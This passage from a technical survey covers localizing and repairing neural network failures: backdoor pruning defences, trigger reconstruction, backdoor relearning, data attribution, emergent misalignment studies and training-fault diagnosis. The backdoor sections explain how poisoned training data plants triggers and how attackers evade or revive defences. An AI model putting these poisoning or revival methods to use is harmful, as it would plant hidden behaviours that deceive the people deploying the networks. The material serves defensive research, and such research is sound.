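They also asked the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Changing the activation of a single neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions.

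The evidence on safety behaviour is less clear. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that intervening on about 5% of a model's neurons, still thousands in a large model, restored 90% of its safety behaviour. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), silencing the 50 neurons ranked most important for safety in Qwen3-4B changed the wording of its refusals but produced no harmful content. The ranking may have been wrong, or other neurons may have compensated, as the backup heads did in GPT-2.

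A behaviour can depend on only a few neurons even if those neurons are polysemantic. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the failure may depend on a single neuron that carries all the information about F, but silencing that neuron still disturbs the 240 inputs with G. Arora and colleagues measured whether a group of neurons was enough for a task, which doesn't show what else those neurons do. Chen and colleagues checked for overlap and found that many of their safety neurons also mattered for helpfulness, with different activation patterns. Silencing those neurons to change one behaviour would therefore risk changing the other.

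## Removing backdoors by pruning neurons

Pruning a neuron removes it from the network permanently, usually by setting its weights to zero. If a few neurons cause a failure and do little else, pruning is the simplest repair because it doesn't require finding new weights. Backdoors seem well suited to pruning because the attacker adds them to a network built for another task, and the neurons behind the attack may contribute little to the network's ordinary outputs.

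### How a backdoor gets in

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by *poisoning* the training set, adding examples that contain the trigger and carry a wrong label. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reproduced such an attack on a network that recognised 1,283 people. They added a particular pair of sunglasses to the photographs of 180 people and labelled those photographs as one chosen person. The trained network identified 97.8% of ordinary photographs correctly, but it identified anyone wearing the sunglasses as the chosen person. In two other attacks, a noise pattern caused a speech recogniser to label a spoken digit as the next one, and a Post-it note caused a network to misclassify traffic signs. Companies run this risk when they pay someone else to train a network or download a finished one.

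An experimenter who poisons the training data knows where the failure came from and can produce it by adding the trigger to an input. They can also train the same network without the poisoned examples for comparison, which isn't possible with ordinary errors. Researchers measure a repair by its *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs on which the network gives the attacker's intended answer, and its *clean accuracy*, the share of ordinary inputs the network gets right.

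A repair can damage a network without changing its clean accuracy, for example by breaking 100 correct answers while correcting 100 others. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes aggregate accuracy from preserved performance in this way.

### Removing neurons that clean inputs leave dormant

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use the suspiciousness formulas, because they require failing inputs. Liu and colleagues used only passing inputs. They ran the network on clean examples, averaged the activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removed neurons one by one, starting with the least active. They stopped when clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

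The pruning went through roughly three phases. The first neurons pruned responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing. The next ones responded only to triggered inputs, and the attack success rate fell sharply. After that, pruning reached neurons that the network needed for clean inputs, and accuracy began to fall. The attack success rate dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, so most of the pruned neurons had no apparent role in the backdoor.

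Liu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean examples, and combined it with pruning in a method they call fine-pruning. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence.

| Network | No defence | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

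Fine-tuning alone often fails to remove a backdoor because neurons that output zero on every clean example receive no gradient, so their weights don't change. Traffic signs were the hardest case, partly because any misclassification of a sign with a Post-it note counted as a successful attack.

The rule assumes that the backdoor uses neurons that clean inputs do not activate. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who expects pruning can train the network so that clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons. On the face network, pruning then did not remove the backdoor until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Fine-pruning still reduced the attack success rate to 0% for faces and digits, because fine-tuning can change neurons that clean inputs activate.

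The method also struggled in later experiments. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) applied it to a network that generates molecules. After pruning 20% of the neurons and fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded 67% of the time. At 30%, it succeeded 54% of the time, and the share of valid molecules among the clean outputs had fallen to 86%.

### Reconstructing the trigger first

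A defender who can work out the trigger can make failing inputs. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, proposed searching, for each category, for the smallest patch that makes the network assign every clean image to it:

```
minimise   loss for the category being tested + λ × size of the patch
```

The attacker's category needs only a small patch because training has already given the network a shortcut to it, while an ordinary category needs a patch large enough to overwrite most of what distinguishes the images. Wang and colleagues flagged categories whose patches were unusually small. This method flagged the attacker's category in all six backdoored networks they tested, but in one face recognition network it also flagged 23 categories without backdoors.

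Wang and colleagues compared each neuron's average activation on clean images with its activation on images carrying the reconstructed trigger. They removed the neurons with the largest difference first and stopped when the network no longer responded to the reconstructed trigger. On a traffic sign network, the backdoor worked with only the top 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer, but they had to prune about 30% of the layer to remove it, which lowered accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. They attribute this gap to redundancy, since lower-ranked neurons can still set off the backdoor after the top ones are gone. The two neurons that each caused a failure on their own posed the same problem.

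The results also depended on which layer was pruned. In one face recognition network, pruning the second-to-last layer cut accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%, because the layer had only 160 neurons and many of them were also needed to classify clean images. When Wang and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer instead, the attack success rate fell below 1% on all four networks trained on poisoned data, and accuracy fell by less than 0.8%.

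The method failed on a network whose attacker had designed the trigger to strongly activate particular neurons. The reconstructed trigger was about an eleventh of the size of the real one and was in a different part of the image. After Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons, the reconstructed trigger worked 10.1% of the time, but the real one still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender would have thought the repair had succeeded, because they can test only the reconstructed trigger.

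Training worked better than pruning here. Wang and colleagues added the reconstructed trigger to some clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the networks for one pass through the data. The real trigger then succeeded at most 6.7% of the time on each of the six networks.

### Removing neurons that small changes can switch on

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for backdoor neurons without using the trigger or relying on dormancy alone. They change each neuron's weights and constant by up to 40%, choosing the changes that most harm the network's performance on clean images. For example, if a backdoor neuron's weighted inputs add up to 1.0 on a clean image and its constant is −1.2, the sum is −0.2 and the neuron outputs zero. Raising the weights by 40% and shrinking the constant by 40% gives 1.4 − 0.72 = 0.68, so the neuron activates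 without the trigger.

Wu and Wang found that such changes caused more errors in backdoored networks than in a clean one. In the backdoored networks, most of the errors also went to the attacker's category. Their method gives each neuron a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and adjusts the masks to minimise

```
α × loss on clean images
+ (1 − α) × loss on clean images under the most damaging changes
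```

With α at 0.2, they then prune every neuron whose mask is below 0.2. The next table shows their results averaged over six attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, where each defence used 500 clean images.

| Defence | Average attack success | Highest for any attack | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 100% | |
| Fine-tuning, small steps | 12.4% | 47.2% | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuning, larger steps | 3.0% | 10.2% | 7.0 |
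| Fine-pruning | 21.3% | 65.4% | 2.0 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.2% | 4.0% | 1.5 |

The method is less reliable when the search for damaging changes is too thorough. Against an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image, a one-step search pruned 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons and left the attack success rate at 0.46%, while a ten-step search pruned 296 and left it at 31.34%. Wu and Wang explain that strong perturbations make healthy neurons sensitive as well, so the method can no longer separate them from the backdoor neurons. Clean networks also contain sensitive neurons, so sensitivity alone doesn't show that a neuron is part of a backdoor.

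### Language models

Pruning defences for language models often remove weights or attention heads instead of neurons. The *BackdoorLLM* benchmark (2024) includes a version of the dormancy rule that removes half of a model's weights, prioritising those with low magnitude and low activation on Wikipedia text.

Pruning results are weaker for language models than for images. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compared several ways of choosing attention heads to prune. The defended models kept an accuracy of about 91% to 93% on clean inputs, but the trigger still flipped between 28% and 36% of the labels. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) pruned heads whose attention drifts when the trigger is present, to test whether they cause the backdoor rather than to defend against it. Accuracy on film reviews containing the trigger rose by at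 most 22.29%, so the heads contribute to the backdoor, but much of it works without them.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested a backdoor in the component that retrieves documents for an AI search agent. After the researchers pruned 30% of the weights and fine-tuned on clean data, the trigger still lowered the agent's score for correct answers by about 29 points on one set of questions and 24 on another. In a second defence, the researchers planted their own backdoor and then trained it away, hoping this would also remove the original. This removed their own backdoor completely but left the original in place.

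Reconstructing triggers is also harder in text. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored language models, with clean controls. Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one. They converged on strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. Testing about 24,000 candidate words and ranking them by attack success found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates. Some of their backdoors have no trigger word and activate whenever the text is about a certain person.

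Hughes and colleagues also studied how the attacks relate to the models' weights. They found that backdoors work through different mechanisms from the strings that make any model comply, which let them rule out many false triggers.

### Were the pruned neurons the backdoor?

Successful pruning shows that a backdoor can be repaired at the removed neurons, but several results suggest that those neurons were not a distinct part that the attacker had added. Wang and colleagues could remove the same backdoor from two different layers, with different losses of accuracy. On a small digit classifier, Wu and Wang reduced the attack success rate to 0.43% by pruning two neurons in the second layer. Pruning 150 neurons in a later layer reduced accuracy much more and still left the attack success rate at 4.42%. The attack that Liu and colleagues designed to survive pruning worked without dedicated neurons.

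Comparison with a clean network gives a more direct answer, as it did for the neuron scores in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) finds the neurons that respond most to the trigger in a backdoored network, then measures how closely their activations on triggered images after a defence match those before it. The scale runs from 0 for a network that never had the backdoor to 1 for the undefended one. Many defended networks scored high although the attack success rate was close to zero. Their neurons still responded to the trigger in much the same way, and the defence had mainly stopped that response from changing the network's answer.

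A network can still detect a white square without harm if the detection doesn't affect its answer. The detector matters if something can reconnect it to the answer.

### Backdoors that return after further training

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether backdoored networks that a defence has purified easily relearn the backdoor. They trained each network for five more rounds on 1,000 images, of which one to ten were poisoned, depending on the attack. They gave the same training to a network that had never had the backdoor, because a rising attack success rate could otherwise mean that the poisoned images had planted a new one.

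The figures below are average attack success rates for four attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Network | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| Three fine-tuning methods | 0.7% to 3.0% | 87.3% to 98.3% |
| Trigger reconstruction and training | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Training on the real trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
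| Path-aware minimisation | 2.2% | 4.6% |

Before the extra training, the defended networks were nearly indistinguishable from the clean network, which had never had the backdoor. Afterwards, most of the defended networks had the backdoor again, while the clean network had hardly learned it. The defences had therefore left something behind that made the backdoor easy to relearn. The test works only with very few poisoned images. Min and colleagues found that slightly more would teach the backdoor to a clean network too.

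A backdoored network trained on the real trigger with correct labels held up as well as one that never had the backdoor, but this defence requires knowing the trigger. To find out why it worked, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored and purified networks in varying proportions. With most defences, the attack success rate rose above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture. With training on the real trigger, the rate stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored network made up more than 80%. The usual defences had stopped soon after the attack ceased to work, which left the network close to the backdoored original.

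Min and colleagues' path-aware minimisation pushes the weights further from the backdoored network. It uses reconstructed triggers, but at each step it computes the gradient at a point partway back towards the backdoored network, where the attack is stronger. Clean accuracy fell by about two points. The defence was weaker in some settings. For one trigger that was harder to see, the attack success rate after further training reached about 14% on a larger network and on a dataset with 200 categories.

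Attackers who cannot change the weights may still revive a backdoor by altering the trigger. Both Min et al. and Zhu et al. did this on defended networks. In Min et al.'s experiments, the attack success rate rose by 66 points on average, while the altered triggers had little effect on clean networks. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports a similar test of a newer pruning method, in which the success rate stayed below 50% in half of the cases.

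### What carries over to ordinary errors

Each of the three pruning methods depends on a property of backdoors that ordinary errors usually lack. Fine-pruning works only on failures involving neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, but the weights that cause the blurred dogs to be misclassified are also used for sharp photographs. Neural Cleanse needs one small patch that makes the network put every image in the same category, and no such patch explains the scattered mistakes of an ordinary classifier. Adversarial neuron pruning relies on a backdoored network's hidden bias toward one category.

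Localization therefore probably works less well on other failures than on backdoors, as the random controls for CARE and SHARPEN also suggested. However, Chen and colleagues applied one localization method to backdoors, adversarial examples and ordinary wrong predictions, and reported effective repairs for all three.

Developers fixing ordinary errors have one advantage over someone defending against a backdoor. Training on the real trigger worked best, and these developers already have the real failing inputs and can label them correctly. But ordinary failures don't all share a single feature, so correcting the known ones may do little to prevent new ones.

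The relearning test could also be useful outside security. After a repair, a developer could continue ordinary training and check whether the failure returns sooner than it develops in a network that never had it. The comparison network for a backdoor is trained without the poisoned images, but for an ordinary failure the developer would first have to find out which training examples, if any, caused it.

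## Tracing failures to training examples

A developer can test whether certain training examples caused a failure by deleting them, retraining the network and checking whether the failure remains. Testing 50,000 examples one at a time would take 50,000 training runs. *Data attribution* avoids this retraining by giving each training example a score that estimates how much a particular output would change if that example were removed from the training set.

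### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, use a method from statistics, which researchers had mostly applied to small datasets, to estimate how removing one training example would change the trained weights. They calculate how the weights would shift if the example counted slightly less in training, then extrapolate linearly to removing it entirely.

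```
change in test loss            1
when one example is removed ≈ --- × g_test · H⁻¹ g_train
                               n

g_test  = gradient of the loss on the test input
g_train = gradient of the loss on the training example
H       = Hessian: how the gradient of the average training loss
          changes as the weights change
n       = number of training examples
```

The gradient g_train is large for examples that the network fits badly, so outliers and mislabeled examples tend to score high. The Hessian measures how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. If moving the weights in some direction barely affects the loss on most examples, a single example can shift the weights a long way in that direction. The gradient g_test measures how much a shift in the weights affects the output in question.

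Suppose a model has one weight and predicts its value for every input. The loss is half the squared error, and the training examples are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, so training sets the weight to their mean, 2. The gradient for the 6 is 2 − 6 = −4. H is 1, because the gradient rises by 1 for each unit of weight. Removing the 6 should therefore change the weight by (1/5) × (−4) = −0.8, to 1.2. Refitting the model to the other four examples gives 1.0. The estimate falls short because it uses the total curvature of the loss over all five examples, while the refit uses only four.

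The estimate for the loss has a further error because the formula treats the loss as a straight line. On a test value of 1, the loss falls from 0.5 before the removal to 0 after refitting, but the formula predicts a drop of 0.8, which would make the loss negative.

Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for a digit classifier with no hidden layers. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86, even though the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and here it had not. The Hessian is a problem for larger networks because it has a row and a column for every weight, which means 100 trillion entries for ten million weights. Koh and Liang avoid building it by approximating only its effect on g_test.

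They also deliberately caused a failure in a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The training data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They removed 20 children who had not returned, so three of the remaining four had. The model then wrongly classified many children in the test set. It was hard to find the cause from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 input features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. But for one of the misclassified children, the four children left in the training set were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

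### Doubts about deep networks

The formula assumes that training has found the single best set of weights, which is seldom true of a deep network. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that the estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks but often erroneous for very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Accuracy also depended on training settings and the choice of test inputs. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined these experiments, checking both the estimates and the procedures used to validate them.

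Validation is difficult because training is random. Two networks trained on the same data from different starting weights give different outputs, and this difference can hide the tiny effect of deleting one example.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian by asking a different question. Their method, TracIn, estimates how much the test loss fell or rose each time training used the example:

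```
score = sum over saved checkpoints of  step size × (g_train · g_test)
```

In the one-weight model, suppose the weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.01. A step on the 6 moves the weight to 0.06 and lowers the loss on a test value of 1 by about 0.06. Once the weight reaches 2, another step on the 6 raises that loss by about 0.04. TracIn adds up these contributions, so an example that helps early and harms later can score near zero.

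Garima and colleagues argue that deletion is the wrong test when the training set contains near-copies. If two copies of a bad example together caused a failure, deleting one may change nothing. The same problem arises with two neurons that can each cause a failure alone. TracIn can give both copies a high score, but the score doesn't predict what deleting them would do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that using only a few checkpoints may make TracIn's estimates less accurate.

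### Testing predictions against retraining

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a way to test any of these methods, the *linear datamodeling score*:

1. Draw random subsets of the training set.
2. Train a network on each subset and record its output on a test input.
3. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual outputs.

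A score of 1 means that the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order, and a score of 0 is no better than chance. The score depends only on the order of the predicted changes, not their sizes.

One way to do well on this test is to fit the example scores directly to the results of many retraining runs. These *datamodels* are accurate but can require tens or hundreds of thousands of trained networks. TRAK approximates them with far fewer. It treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights, which turns the problem into logistic regression, for which there is a good formula for the effect of deleting one example. To save memory, it compresses each example's gradient into a few thousand random combinations of its entries. It then averages the results over several trained networks. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that the linear assumption causes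 substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too far can destroy this separation.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the slope exactly. It starts from the test loss of the finished network and works backwards through the training updates, each of which depends on the weights from the one before. At each update, it calculates how the test loss would have changed if each example had counted slightly more. It stores only a few intermediate states and recomputes the rest. The method also fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so its predictions are for one particular network and are not obscured by randomness.

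MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every test input. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by running them on weighted mixtures of test inputs and reconstructing the individual scores. The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 classifier and for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters.

| Method | Network and test | Linear datamodeling score | Cost |
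|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | CIFAR-10, half the examples removed | 0.33 to 0.36 | 5 to 100 trained networks |
| MAGIC | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | 0.96 | 3 to 5 training runs per test image |
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B, 1% removed | 0.97 | 3 to 5 training runs per test question |
| MAGIC | CIFAR-10, 500 test images, 1% removed | 0.91 | 500 backward passes |
| MAGIC with mixtures | the same | 0.45 | 100 backward passes |
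| MAGIC with mixtures | the same | 0.34 | 50 backward passes |

TRAK's developers tested it under different conditions from MAGIC's, removing half the training data and averaging over random training runs. When Ilyas and Engstrom compared the methods under MAGIC's conditions, the older ones scored about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. The compute TRAK needs stays roughly constant as the number of test inputs grows, so it remains attractive to a developer with thousands of failures.

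MAGIC also has trouble with long training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 86 million parameters on web text and arithmetic. The values in the backward calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, and after 30,518 steps, 44.7% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth gave usable numbers, but the predictions were poor, scoring 0.17 and 0.22. When they traced only 100 steps from a saved checkpoint of a larger model, the predictions scored between 0.86 and 0.99. MAGIC may therefore be unable to trace a failure that develops over a whole training run, even if it can explain what happened in any short stretch.

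### When examples act together

Developers usually want to delete a group of examples, and these methods predict the group's effect by adding up the individual scores. In the one-weight model, suppose the examples are 1, 1, 1, 6 and 6, with a mean of 3. Removing one 6 lowers the mean to 2.25, a change of −0.75. Removing both lowers it to 1, a change of −2, which is more than twice as large. The influence function predicts −0.6 for each and −1.2 for both. MAGIC would make the same prediction if training reached the mean, because it also extrapolates along a slope, even if it calculates that slope more exactly.

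Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that influence functions' predictions of the effects of removing groups of training examples correlated surprisingly well with the actual effects on real datasets, although the errors in size were large. They also showed that this correlation need not hold in general. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added a term for the curvature that the first-order approximation misses, which improved the correlation for linear models.

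In the experiments with mixtures of test inputs, the accuracy of full MAGIC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 with 1% of the data removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. On a language model fine-tuned on short stories, it stayed above 0.99. For ranking suspect examples, the order of the estimated effects matters more than their size, so estimates that are too small may still lead to the right examples. A developer still has to retrain to find out whether deleting those examples removes the failure.

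### Finding wrong labels and poisoned examples

Wrong labels are a convenient test of tracing methods because experimenters can introduce them deliberately. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of 4,147 emails in a spam dataset and ranked the emails by *self-influence*, the estimated effect of an example on its own loss. Checking and correcting labels in this order repaired the dataset with fewer checks than starting with the highest-loss emails or choosing emails at random.

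Garima and colleagues did the same with CIFAR-10, changing 10% of the labels to the wrong category that the network scored highest. This cut the network's accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for an influence function and another method. Correcting the labels found with TracIn and retraining also recovered more accuracy than with the other two methods.

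Poisoned examples are another kind of planted fault. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, includes training texts with false facts, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". The experimenters removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each fact and retrained the models, which then gave the false answers less often when attribution methods had chosen the examples than when simpler baselines had. *TraceGuard* (2026) filters poisoned examples out of multimodal training data using several features of each example instead of an influence score. Removing the flagged examples and retraining suppressed attacks almost as well as removing every poisoned example, while removing the same number at random did not. The effect on ordinary performance varied between tasks.

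Retraining a large model can be too expensive, so some developers use *unlearning*, which continues training to undo what the model learned from the chosen examples. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies this to text summarisers that an attacker has trained to write, for instance, negative summaries of positive documents. It ranks the training pairs by influence, filters the top of the list by meaning, and updates the model to raise its loss on the pairs that remain. Computing the influence scores took under an hour on one graphics processor for models of 400 million parameters. Unlike retraining, unlearning changes the finished weights, so it doesn't test whether the failure would have arisen without those examples.

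### Tracing the behaviour of language models

*Emergent misalignment* is a failure in which a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and asked it 44 questions, ten times each. A second model judged about 45% of the answers to be misaligned. The team then scored the training examples, removed 20% of them and retrained the model 12 times for each choice of examples to remove.

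| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful | about 45% |

Removing the most influential examples did little to repair the model. 40% of the answers were still misaligned, which is unsurprising because every remaining example was also bad advice. The evidence for the ranking itself is stronger. The scores distinguished between examples that a safety classifier rated equally unacceptable, and models trained on only the most influential tenth were much more misaligned than those trained on the least influential tenth.

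The responsible examples depended partly on the model. Scores from other models were less effective for filtering OLMo's data than OLMo's own scores. Between training runs of the same model, the rankings correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Lee and colleagues found almost no agreement between runs, with correlations of at most 0.09, although the same kinds of data stood out each time. The difference may come from the experiments, since Paulo and colleagues adjusted a model that was already trained and scored its behaviour over many questions, whereas Lee and colleagues scored small blocks of text in models that were still learning arithmetic from scratch. Where rankings vary this much, deleting the example responsible for a failure in one training run may not prevent the failure in the next.

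Deleting a whole kind of data can have a clearer effect. Lee and colleagues continued training a model from a point where its arithmetic skill was just appearing. When they deleted the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of data at random.

Attribution has also helped with failures that nobody planted. During training on human preferences, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traced this to particular training examples by comparing them with the model's internal activations, and filtering out those examples before retraining significantly reduced the behaviour. According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Anthropic found that certain datasets had caused its model Claude to hallucinate details from fictional stories about misaligned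 AI.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) argues that one training example's effect is spread too thinly over a large model's weights, so it traces outputs through activations instead. *Concept Influence* (2026) traces concepts inside the model, such as "evil", to training data, instead of tracing single outputs. In one experiment, ordinary instruction training raised harmful outputs by about two percentage points. Training on only the "safest" 5% of the same data gave equal capability and a substantially lower score for evil. During training, *IF-GUIDE* (2025) penalises examples that promote toxic language, on the grounds that filtering them out has generally been less effective than other measures.

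An Alignment Forum post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, reports much poorer results for ordinary behaviour. It tested language model judges, activation-based methods and an approximate influence function on the training data behind OLMo's general manner as an assistant. For most behaviours, removing the examples these methods picked worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet deleting 10% of the documents did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often. The methods did work when bad examples were deliberately mixed into harmless data. Most of the general behaviours also appeared after training on a narrow part of the data, so many different examples could probably produce them. Deletion seems to work best when a failure depends on a limited set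 of examples that introduced something new.

### How close this comes to the origin

Data attribution comes closest to the origin of a failure of the kinds of localization covered so far, because it examines the training and not only the finished network. If the failure disappears when a developer deletes the suspected examples and retrains, but remains when the developer deletes random examples instead, the suspected examples contributed to it. Attribution scores are only predictions of this result.

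Even then, the examples need not contain an error. The four children in the hospital data had accurate records. Their influence was high because the experimenters had removed the 20 children who would have balanced them. That removal caused the failure, but a ranking of the training set cannot include missing examples. Similarly, a ranking might point to the few blurred dogs in the collection of animal photographs, when the remedy is to add more of them.

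Developers can partly get around this by scoring candidates from outside the training set. Garima and colleagues note that TracIn can estimate the effect an unused example would have had at each checkpoint, but someone has to supply the example first. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to guide the collection of new demonstrations for robots. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cautions that the examples that have influenced a model most so far are not necessarily the best ones for training it further.

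The training data may also be unavailable. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looked for the source of internal features that control misalignment in four models whose weights are public but whose training data is not. It searched a substitute collection of text and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Such texts are plausible sources, but without the original data, researchers cannot remove them and retrain to check.

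The scores also do not show why an example matters. Paulo and colleagues found that influential bad advice tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these qualities changed the model less than selecting them by influence. A fault in the training code would be even harder to recognise from such a ranking, because it can distort what the network learns from every example.

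## Finding faults in training programs and settings

Several tools look for mistakes in the training program by monitoring training or checking the program's code. They point to things a developer can edit, such as the loss function or the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

### Is locating neurons a detour?

In *DeepFD*, Cao, Wen and colleagues (2022) argue that looking for suspicious neurons "might be a detour". In their view, many failures come from mistakes in the training program, and knowing which neuron is suspicious does little to help a developer fix them. Adjusting the neuron's weights may even hide the problem. If the network improves, the developer may stop looking and leave a mistake, such as the wrong loss function, in place for the next training run.

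The last point is strong, but the claim that developers can't act on neurons is weaker. Arachne and similar methods change the weights automatically, so nobody has to understand what a neuron does. Someone who downloaded a trained network also has no training program to correct.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prediction need not mean a fault in the program. The classifier that fails on blurred dogs may have a correct training program but lack blurred photographs of dogs in its training data, and editing the program will not add them.

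The 58 faulty programs in *DeepFD*, taken from Stack Overflow and GitHub, all performed poorly overall. One classifies handwritten digits with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. Such a network has learned nothing, so adjusting a few neurons would be pointless. Most of the networks in the neuron experiments, by contrast, had learned their task and went wrong on some inputs. The argument is therefore convincing for networks that barely work, but less so for a good classifier that makes one kind of mistake.

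### The symptoms of a faulty setting

A wrong setting, such as a learning rate that is too high, can leave traces in training. If a network has one weight w and the loss is w²/2, the gradient is w and the best value is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step turns w into 0.9w, which shrinks towards 0. With a learning rate of 3, each step turns w into w − 3w = −2w. Starting from 1, the weight goes to −2, 4 and −8, and after ten steps it is 1,024. After 128 steps, it is too large for the usual 32-bit number format, and the computer stores "infinity". Further arithmetic can then give "not a number".

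Other faults leave different traces.

| Fault | Effect on training | Typical symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too low | Each step hardly moves the weights | Weights stay the same, loss does not fall |
| Data not normalised, such as pixels from 0 to 255 instead of −1 to 1 | Neurons receive very large sums | Values explode, or neurons get stuck at their limits |
| Sigmoid function, which squeezes sums into the range 0 to 1, in many layers | Each layer multiplies the gradient by at most 0.25 | Gradients vanish in the early layers |
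| Wrong activation function in the last layer | The network cannot produce the right answers | Outputs out of range, accuracy does not rise |
| Layers whose sizes do not fit together | Numbers do not reach the right neurons | An error message, or lost data |

If ten layers use the sigmoid function and the weights are around 1, the gradient that reaches the first layer is at most about a millionth of its original size. The early layers then learn almost nothing, even though an ordinary debugger would find no error in the program.

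Symptoms are easier to detect than their causes. *DeepDiagnosis* (Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues, 2021) lists possible causes for eight symptoms, drawn from earlier research. A badly chosen learning rate is on all eight lists, and poor starting weights are on most of them. A symptom can therefore come from any of several faults, and the tools differ mainly in how they trace it to its cause.

### Watching values during training

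Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021), in *DeepLocalize*, add a monitoring function to programs written with Keras, a widely used library for building networks. After each batch of examples, the function checks the output of every layer before and after its activation function, then the loss and accuracy. It then works backwards through the layers and checks the weights and their changes. Training stops at the first of these signs:

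- a value is infinite or not a number,
- a layer's average output has been zero too often,
- an average has not changed for 50 steps,
- the loss or accuracy has stopped improving.

The tool reports the layer and whether the sign appeared on the way forward or backward.

One of DeepLocalize's test programs is a digit classifier with 10% accuracy. It has a layer of 30 neurons and a layer of 10, with no activation function on either. It uses squared error as its loss and a learning rate of 3. DeepLocalize's checks on the forward pass found nothing, but after about two seconds of training the tool stopped the program and reported an error in the backward pass through layer 2. The loss is computed last before the backward pass, so a developer can guess that the loss function is at fault.

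That guess is right but incomplete. The recorded repair replaces the squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and also adds a sigmoid function to the first layer and softmax to the second, which raises accuracy to 96%. The learning rate stays at 3, perhaps because sigmoid and softmax keep the values within bounds.

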